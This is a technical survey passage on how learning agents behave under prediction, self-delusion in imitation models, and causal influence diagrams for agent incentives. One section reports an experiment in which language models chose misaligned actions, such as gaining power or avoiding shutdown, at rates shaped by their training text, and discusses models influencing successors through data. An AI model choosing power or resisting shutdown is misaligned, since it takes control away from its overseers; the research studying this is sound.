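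The result would be different if the predictor foresaw each individual action with, say, 99% accuracy. One-boxing would then pay $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, and an ordinary learner would soon discover that one-boxing pays more.

### Where learning can settle

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about where such learners can end up. A policy π is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given that others expect π:

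$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a\mid s)=\max_{a'}q_\pi(a'\mid s)$$

Suppose a learner eventually takes only the actions it values most highly, and its values become accurate if its policy converges. Then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If it converged to any other, it would come to value some action more highly than one it was taking, and would change its behaviour.

A ratifiable policy, like a performatively stable predictor, is not always the best choice overall. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, but it is also the worst policy.

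There can be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, because switching to A against an opponent who always chooses B earns nothing. A learner can therefore settle on B and earn 1 instead of 2.

In other cases no single action is a stable choice. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the traveller's policy and waits in one of the two cities. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability p, so does Death, and the values are

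$$q(\text{Damascus})=10\,(1-p),\qquad q(\text{Aleppo})=10\,p$$

Aleppo looks better if the traveller always stays in Damascus, and Damascus looks better if the traveller always flees to Aleppo. The two cities are equally good only at p = ½, when the traveller is as likely to stay as to flee. This is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average payoff of 5.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and changes of state vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Many learners are "ε-greedy", which means they take the action with the highest estimate except for a small share of random choices. They always strongly favour one city, so they can't settle on an even split. A "softmax" learner gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates and gradually becomes more decisive. In simulations of a variant where the best policy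 goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even these softmax learners provably never settle. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Simulated ε-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves, favoring each for longer and longer periods. The researchers believe, but haven't proved, that even the long-run frequency of each move never settles.

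A learner that never settles on one action can still do well. Suppose an ε-greedy learner currently one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and estimates each action's value by the average of its past payoffs. Its occasional random two-boxing pays about $1,001,000, so the estimate for two-boxing eventually overtakes the one for one-boxing. The learner switches, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the learner gets $1,000. Two-boxing loses its $1,000 advantage once about one in a thousand of its payoffs is this low, so the learner soon switches back and one-boxes nearly all the time. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies allow this outcome. But a learner that starts out two-boxing gets almost nothing when it randomly tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing.

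### Agents that compare policies

An agent could avoid the trap by estimating the value of whole policies. If it one-boxed for a month and then two-boxed for a month, its average payoffs would be $1,000,000 and $1,000. Bell and colleagues suggest this approach but leave open how practical it is.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does compare policies. It follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that cannot hope to include the true environment among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can average over its hypotheses as a Bayesian agent does, but where it has no grounds for giving them probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst of them:

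$$V(\pi)=\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\,\in\,\Psi(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

Here f is the total reward, μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight and b is a constant. If every λ is 1 and every b is 0, V(π) is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set Ψ(π). When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian agent drops them, while the infra-Bayesian agent adds their expected reward to b before rescaling. If the ruled-out histories had half the probability and an average reward of 4, b would rise by 2. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, when those histories were still possible.

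In the researchers' version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and $10 and the predictor has accuracy α. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), and the average payoff is

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, by a small amount changes the expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1 times that amount, which is positive if the predictor's accuracy α exceeds 0.55. The agent correctly one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. It also found the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

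These successes provide little evidence about learning, because the researchers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The agent also did not need the worst-case rule, since any agent that used this information to compute each policy's average payoff would have made the same choice.

The worst-case rule mattered in a different test, where nobody predicted the agent. One of two levers paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also sometimes cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with one. The table shows the agents that always took the action they valued most, and measures regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

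| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, and made no difference compared with one whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, it led to about a hundred times as much regret. The levers differ in reward by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times.

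Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a single repeated decision, a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't get closer to the best policy with experience. Nobody has yet shown that such an agent can learn from experience how others respond to its policy.

### Expectations in the training data

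People's expectations can also affect an agent through its training. Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers, research on deceptive AI and news about earlier models. When developers prompt a model to act as an AI assistant, it may behave as AI systems do in that text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose well for one model and badly for the other.

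The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI system to gain power, avoid being shut down or pursue some other aim against its developers' wishes. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training:

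| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-back scenarios. Because the researchers chose what text each model received, these differences are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers.

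These results are weaker evidence about how a model would act. The two sets of scenarios came from different sources, but the same AI model wrote both in the same two-choice format, and the added documents explained why the AI had rejected the worse option. The models may therefore have learned which kind of answer to give in such scenarios. The models were also too small for tests that involve using tools or carrying out a long task. The researchers could do only one training run per condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

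All four models then went through the same post-training on sample conversations and people's preferences between answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model with the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to train away. In further runs, however, bad examples late in training did lasting harm. Good examples in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as good examples throughout, with final misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2%.

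A model could influence its successors in this way if its behaviour changed what people wrote about AI and developers trained later models on that writing. The experiment tested only the second step. Other language models wrote the added documents for the experiment, with thousands for each of the 2,671 scenarios. A deployed model's behaviour would reach the training data through news stories, complaints, research papers and jokes, mixed with text about other AI systems, and developers might filter some of it out. To estimate a model's effect on its successors, researchers would also need to know how much of this text would have been different without that model.

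## When an agent takes its own actions as evidence

Developers can turn a model that predicts people's actions into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts. A program that predicts a chess master's next move can play chess this way, and a language model can write text one word at a time. The method can fail if the people in the training data knew something that the model can't observe. Their actions were evidence of what they knew, and the model learned to treat them as evidence. When the model acts, it treats its own actions the same way, even though it chose them without that knowledge. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting mistakes self-delusions.

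### The prize and the frog

A small example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model watches many games, seeing only which box the expert opens and what is inside. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model plays. It copies the expert's frequencies, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. Write Θ for the box with the prize, A for the chosen box and O for its contents. If the model conditions on its choice, it reasons that an expert picks box 1 only when the prize is there, so P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and

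$$P(\text{prize}\mid A=1)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,A=1)\,P(\theta\mid A=1)=1$$

If it treats the choice as an intervention, its belief about Θ stays at the prior:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(A=1))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,A=1)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The causal graph has an arrow from Θ to A, because the prize's location determined the expert's choice, and arrows from Θ and A to O, because what the player finds depends on both. Intervening on A cuts the arrow from Θ to A and leaves the other two in place. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example from Pearl, about a farmer's sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can guess the season, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so.

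The mistake can be costly. If the prize is worth $100 and somebody offers $60 for the unopened box, the deluded model refuses, although the box is worth only $50 on average.

The model can't learn from its records that it should treat its own actions as interventions. Suppose a host waits until the player has chosen and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The causal arrow now runs from the choice, A, to the prize's location, Θ, and the model's certain prediction of a prize is correct. But the records would look the same as before.

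### Losses that strengthen a false belief

One might expect a few frogs to cure the model, but feedback doesn't always help. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best. After it pulls lever a and sees outcome o, the two ways of updating are

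$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid do(a),o)$$

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ). The expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best lever as if some other lever is. A loss on lever 3 is a third as likely if it is the best. A model that conditions on its own pull multiplies 6 by ⅓, so every losing pull *doubles* its odds that lever 3 is the best. A model that intervenes divides the odds by 3:

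| Losing pulls of lever 3 | Belief that it is the best, conditioning | Belief that it is the best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run with conditioning, the model pulled the same bad lever 19 times and won five times. In another, it mostly pulled a different bad lever. In all three runs with intervening, the model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

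The intervening model in effect draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This is a well-known exploration method called Thompson sampling. (Some researchers build agents that condition on their own actions by design, for reasons that belong with agents that predict themselves.)

### When the error cannot arise

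Self-delusion requires a hidden cause that affects both the agent's actions and what follows them. If the model's input shows which box holds the prize, its choice adds no information, and conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as intervening on it. The error is also small when observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error because the environment μ takes the agent's action as an input, and the agent makes no inference about what caused the action.

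More demonstrations don't help with self-delusion, because the model with the boxes already predicts the expert perfectly. The compounding errors of imitation learning, by contrast, shrink as the model's predictions improve. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy much like DAgger, using an expert who knows the hidden fact.

This requires an expert to be available. A fixed log isn't enough, because if the expert in the log opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the log doesn't show what happens next. The engineers can't fill in the outcome from another game in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from such logs.

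### Retraining on the model's own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining a model on its own actions can remove the delusion without an expert. The model chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, so it finds the prize in only half of its own games, and a model trained on those games alone predicts 50%. Training on a mix of expert games and the model's own would only reduce the error. With 100 of each, the chosen box holds the prize in 150 of 200 games, so a model that can't tell the two kinds apart predicts 75%.

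Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five had random correct settings that only the experts knew. A small model trained on the experts' games learned that the lock opens once the player has flipped the last switches. Retraining the model on its own games reduced the error in its predictions of success from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero means no error. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining corrected its overconfidence without revealing the code.

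A model can also draw false conclusions about who is acting. In a card game from the same paper, a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and developers then ask it for a winner's moves. Random players who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with hearts, and the model does the same two-thirds of the time. If it started with diamonds, it would pick diamonds twice more and win, but it makes its first choice as if a less competent player would make the other two.

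Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this too. The model now always wins when it starts with diamonds and still wins half the time when it starts with hearts, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with diamonds. The probability goes from ⅓ to ½, ⅔, ⅘ and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem of this kind if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

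### Tests on language models

Douglas and colleagues suggest that self-delusion may contribute to language models' false statements. A model that lacks information about who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell". A person who names Maxwell as the author usually knows that he is, so the model may continue as if its own guess were a fact. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

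Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, though they did not call it self-delusion. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to its previous total. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one.

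Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. If so, the effect is more like the card game than the boxes, because the hidden cause is the writer's competence. But the experiment can't isolate self-delusion. To do that, researchers would have to compare how a model responds to the same words when it wrote them and when someone else did.

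Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by their earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely text, or because the history left out their earlier reasoning. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns from the history reduced the effect, while asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. The difficulty of each step may also matter. The models in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) were more reliable at keeping a written counter that rose by one at each step than Sinha and colleagues' models were at keeping a running sum.

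Developers now also create informed experts on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, which Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a language model attempts a problem while a copy that has also seen the solution rates every possible next word. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for agents and calls it a "fundamental challenge" to transfer skills learned with extra information to a model that must act without it.

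*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the model can at best match the copy's probabilities averaged over everything the copy might have seen. In the box example, averaging "open box 1" and "open box 2" gives each box a probability of one half, so the model ends up uncertain, as it should be. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model had gone wrong, an informed copy that continued from the failed attempt reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the model itself. A copy that saw an unrelated solution was right only 32% of the time, so the advantage came from the content of the solution.

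Sometimes the model learns nothing from the informed copy. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which an answer is a string of zeros and ones, and is correct if all the digits are the same. The model picks digits at random, so it gets a string of ten right about 0.2% of the time. The informed copy is given the last digit of the model's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. Following this advice would always produce a correct answer, but the digits written so far don't indicate whether the last one will be 0 or 1. The averaged advice therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, which the model already does.

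If the model learned from the copy's finished answers instead, it would succeed every time. It would write a random first digit, take it as a sign of what the copy knew, and repeat it. Treating its own action as evidence does no harm here, because either digit is correct as long as the model repeats it.

### How much causal knowledge an agent needs

The model with the boxes needs to represent that the prize's location was settled before the choice. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask how much of this kind of causal knowledge an agent needs to cope with changes in its environment. They consider *local interventions*, which change a variable using only its own current value, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a constant. They prove that if an agent knows which intervention has occurred and responds optimally to any mixture of local interventions,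 then in almost all decision problems they consider, its policies are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to its regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches its bet. For example, an agent bets each morning on whether a pavement is slippery, which it is on 20% of mornings. A researcher announces that a hose will make it slippery with probability r. The agent should bet on "slippery" when r + (1 − r) × 0.2 exceeds ½, which is when r exceeds 37.5%. If the researcher also announces that the sprinkler will run all night and the agent now switches at r = 16.7%, then by the same formula it thinks the pavement has a 40% chance of being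 slippery with the sprinkler on and no hose. The researcher can thus learn from the agent's bets what it knows about the sprinkler's effect. In past records, the sprinkler might have been associated with fewer slippery mornings if it ran only in dry weather.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment. This holds for the boxes, because opening one doesn't move the prize, but not for a recommender that changes its viewers' tastes. Richens and Everitt say that the theorem doesn't cover Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state, but they expected the result to extend to such cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and applied it to settings with several agents and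 to sequences of decisions with hidden states.

The robustness requirement is still very strong, because Richens and Everitt's agent must cope with local interventions on *every* variable in its environment, including hidden ones. A program that does well on only a few kinds of change may have learned much less about its environment.

### World models in agents that reach goals

A related theorem replaces changes in the environment with changes of goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

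$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 6 percentage points when n = 101 and about 2 when n = 1,001.

The method is again to find where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent will pull a lever 100 times and must commit in advance to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. If the agent switches from "more" to "at most" around k = 20, we can infer that the lever works about 20% of the time. This requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must reach in the next step, its policy may contain no information about these probabilities.

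They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach new goals than to adapt to new environments. Suppose a button turns on a lamp and a heater at the same moment. An agent can use the button to get light or heat without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the heater. It needs to know this only if somebody might remove the lamp.

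The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables but not decisions that change the environment. The 2025 theorem allows such decisions but requires the agent to see the full state, so it doesn't cover the box game, where the prize is hidden. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. Nayebi shows that when part of the state is hidden, a capable agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions, but the agent's behaviour doesn't in general reveal the hidden dynamics.

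In both theorems, "must have learned" means that somebody could work out the model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Nayebi also shows that the recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions only to the extent that choosing an action amounts to do(action). Any gap between the conditional and interventional probabilities adds to the error bound. In the experts' records of the box game, that gap is ½, the difference between certainty and a coin toss.

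Richens and colleagues' theorem and Nayebi's result for fully visible environments both assume that the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action never changes. So neither covers the self-driving car example in the previous section, where other drivers respond to the policy itself.

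## Causal influence diagrams

The theorems at the end of the previous section recover a causal model from an agent's behaviour. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, even before the agent is trained. They start with a causal model of the environment and the agent's objective, and work out which parts of the environment the agent has a reason to influence.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal version of these diagrams to predict how a machine learning system will behave if it learns to do well on its objective.

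### Nodes, links and functions

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph whose arrows show direct causal effects and never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, such as a user's opinions.
- Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes stand for what the agent tries to maximise. They have no outgoing arrows, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.

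An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. If there is no such arrow, the agent must decide without knowing the value.

Everitt and colleagues use a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The user has some opinions to begin with, and the recommender sees only a model of them based on past behaviour. The posts may change the user's opinions, and both the posts and the changed opinions affect the clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

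- original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts shown → later opinions
- posts shown → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

"Posts shown" is the decision, "clicks" is the utility, and the other three are chance nodes.

The graph shows which variables affect which, but not how or how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds this information. Like the structural causal models described earlier, it has an independent noise variable for each node, but the decision has no function until somebody chooses a policy. Once a policy is chosen, do(X = x) has its usual meaning.

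### Instrumental control incentives

To ask whether the agent has a reason to influence a variable X, we imagine changing only the part of the decision's effect that runs through X. Let $X_d$ be the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the agent acts as it actually does but X takes the value $X_d$. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

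$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\;\ne\;E_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

where o is what the agent has observed. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, add that o must be an observation with a positive probability.

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a diagram with one decision, an incentive to control a variable X is possible exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. The recommender's diagram contains the path posts shown → later opinions → clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to control the later opinions. It cannot have an incentive to control the original opinions or the model of them, because no directed path leads from the posts to either.

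Numbers show what this incentive can do. Suppose the recommender shows each user 100 posts, which are either all neutral or all partisan. A user who starts out moderate stays moderate after neutral posts, but becomes polarised with probability 0.6 after partisan ones. The expected clicks are:

| | User is moderate | User is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 30 | 25 |
| Partisan posts | 20 | 50 |

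Neutral posts earn 30 clicks from a moderate user. Partisan posts earn an expected 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, so the optimal policy shows partisan posts. To test for an incentive, we keep the partisan posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after neutral ones. Expected clicks fall from 38 to 20, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions.

If the user's opinions stayed moderate, partisan posts would earn ten fewer clicks than neutral ones, so the recommender gains from partisan posts only because they change the user. A program that tried both kinds of post on many users and counted the clicks would arrive at the same policy without any plan to polarise them. Whether a particular learner discovers and follows such an incentive depends on how its engineers train it.

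The recommender's incentive to control opinions can differ from user to user. Suppose that, according to the model of opinions, a user is already polarised and no posts would change that. Then swapping in the opinions they would have had after other posts makes no difference, so the recommender has no incentive to control that user's opinions.

The definition requires only that the two expectations differ. Suppose moderate users clicked on 45 of the 100 partisan posts and polarised users on 40. Partisan posts would then earn 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 45 = 42 clicks, still more than 30, but they would earn 45 if opinions stayed moderate. The recommender would lose three clicks by polarising people, but it would still have an incentive under the definition, because it would gain if it could control opinions separately from its choice of posts.

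An agent can change a variable as a side effect, even if it has no incentive to control that variable. Suppose a recommender shows partisan posts to get clicks, and the posts also keep users awake at night. If tiredness doesn't affect clicks, the recommender has no incentive to control how much users sleep, but they will still sleep less.

### Why the path criterion works

The criterion is *sound*, meaning that there can be no incentive without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so $X_d$ = X. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal.

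The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that if there is such a path, some choice of functions produces an incentive. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, the utility is the number that reaches the end, and everything else is constant. The agent does best by choosing 1, which earns 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the agent would earn 0, so there is an incentive on X.

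A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. If polarised and moderate users clicked equally often on every kind of post, the recommender would have no incentive to control opinions, although the graph would be the same. Completeness means that no test that uses only the graph can rule out more incentives, because for every remaining path, some system with that graph has the incentive. To find out whether a given recommender has it, researchers need data on how posts change opinions and how opinions change clicks.

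### Value of control and response incentives

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could get more reward by setting it directly, even if none of its actions can do so. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. The resignation has value of control, but if no move can cause it, the program has no instrumental control incentive on it.

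An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy would react to some change in it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so an optimal predictor responds to race even though race isn't one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes this incentive. Designers may want a response incentive in other cases, such as on a shutdown button.

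The recommender's diagram allows these incentives:

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Model of opinions | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Later opinions | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

The recommender might benefit from a more accurate model of its users, but choosing posts doesn't give it one. It can't respond to their later opinions because those form only after it has chosen.

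### Testing whether something is an agent

The criterion assumes that somebody has correctly identified the decisions and utilities, which can be difficult for a program made of several learning parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a definition that researchers can test by experiment: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the perfect shape for blocking a pipe, but it would have the same shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

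The experiments use a *mechanised graph*, which gives every variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Arrows between mechanisms show, for example, that the policy depends on how some part of the environment works. Researchers can use the graph to distinguish two kinds of intervention. They can change a variable once, after the agent has settled on a policy and can no longer adapt, or they can change the variable's mechanism for every trial, so that the agent can learn about the change.

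In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30.

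Now the researcher changes the rule for placing the cheese, so that it is on the right in only 10% of trials. The probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left, so the researcher draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. The mouse would also reverse its choice if the floor were so slippery that it usually ended up on the wrong side, so the researcher draws an arrow from the ice to the policy too. The researcher tests every pair of nodes this way, varying one and checking whether the other responds while all the remaining nodes are held fixed.

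Further tests show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the researcher hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, so the mouse still adapts to changes in how the researcher places the cheese. It stops only if its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

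An arrow is *terminal* if it remains when the researcher cuts off the further effects of the variable it comes from, but disappears when the researcher cuts off the effects of the variable it leads to. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both tests. The procedure labels a variable a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing terminal arrow, and a decision if its mechanism has an incoming one. It correctly identifies the cheese as the mouse's utility and the choice of direction as the mouse's decision.

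Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under fairly strong assumptions. For instance, researchers must be able to change every mechanism freely, and agents must respond optimally. The procedure also assumes that different agents have separate utilities, so it treats a human and a robot with the same utility as a single agent. The result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the cheese is missing from the model, the mouse's position looks like its utility.

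By this definition, whether something is an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues regard the process of training a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. A trained program that can still adapt to new circumstances while running might count as an agent on its own.

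A wrong diagram can hide an incentive. Many reinforcement learners consist of a critic, which estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose actions. The critic's objective is to make accurate estimates. In a seemingly reasonable diagram with the critic as the only agent, no path from its estimates to its utility passes through the state of the environment or the reward. By the criterion, the critic then has no incentive to influence either, although the program as a whole learns to influence both.

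Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the actor and critic as two agents, so the criterion for one agent doesn't apply. If a modeller instead treats them as one agent that chooses actions to obtain reward, applying the criterion gives the expected incentives on the state and the reward.

### Several agents in one diagram

In 2003, Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents. In a *multi-agent influence diagram*, each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives these diagrams a causal interpretation and calls the result *causal games*.

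In their main example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy. The payoffs are:

| | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Worker 5, firm 3 | Worker 0, firm −1 |
| Lazy | Worker 5, firm −2 | Worker 0, firm 0 |

University also costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2.

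This game has several Nash equilibria. In one kind, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree, so workers get an average payoff of 5. In another, everybody goes and the firm hires all graduates, so the average payoff is 3.5. The firm then learns nothing from a degree, but workers still get one because the firm would reject people without a degree at least 40% of the time. In a third equilibrium, half of the hard-working workers and none of the lazy ones go to university, and the average payoff is 4.

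Koller and Milch call the worker's decision rule *strategically relevant* to the firm's if changing the worker's rule can make the firm's best rule stop being the best. To test for this in the graph, we add a node for the worker's rule, with an arrow into the worker's decision. We then check whether this node could provide any further information about the firm's utility, given the firm's decision and what the firm observed.

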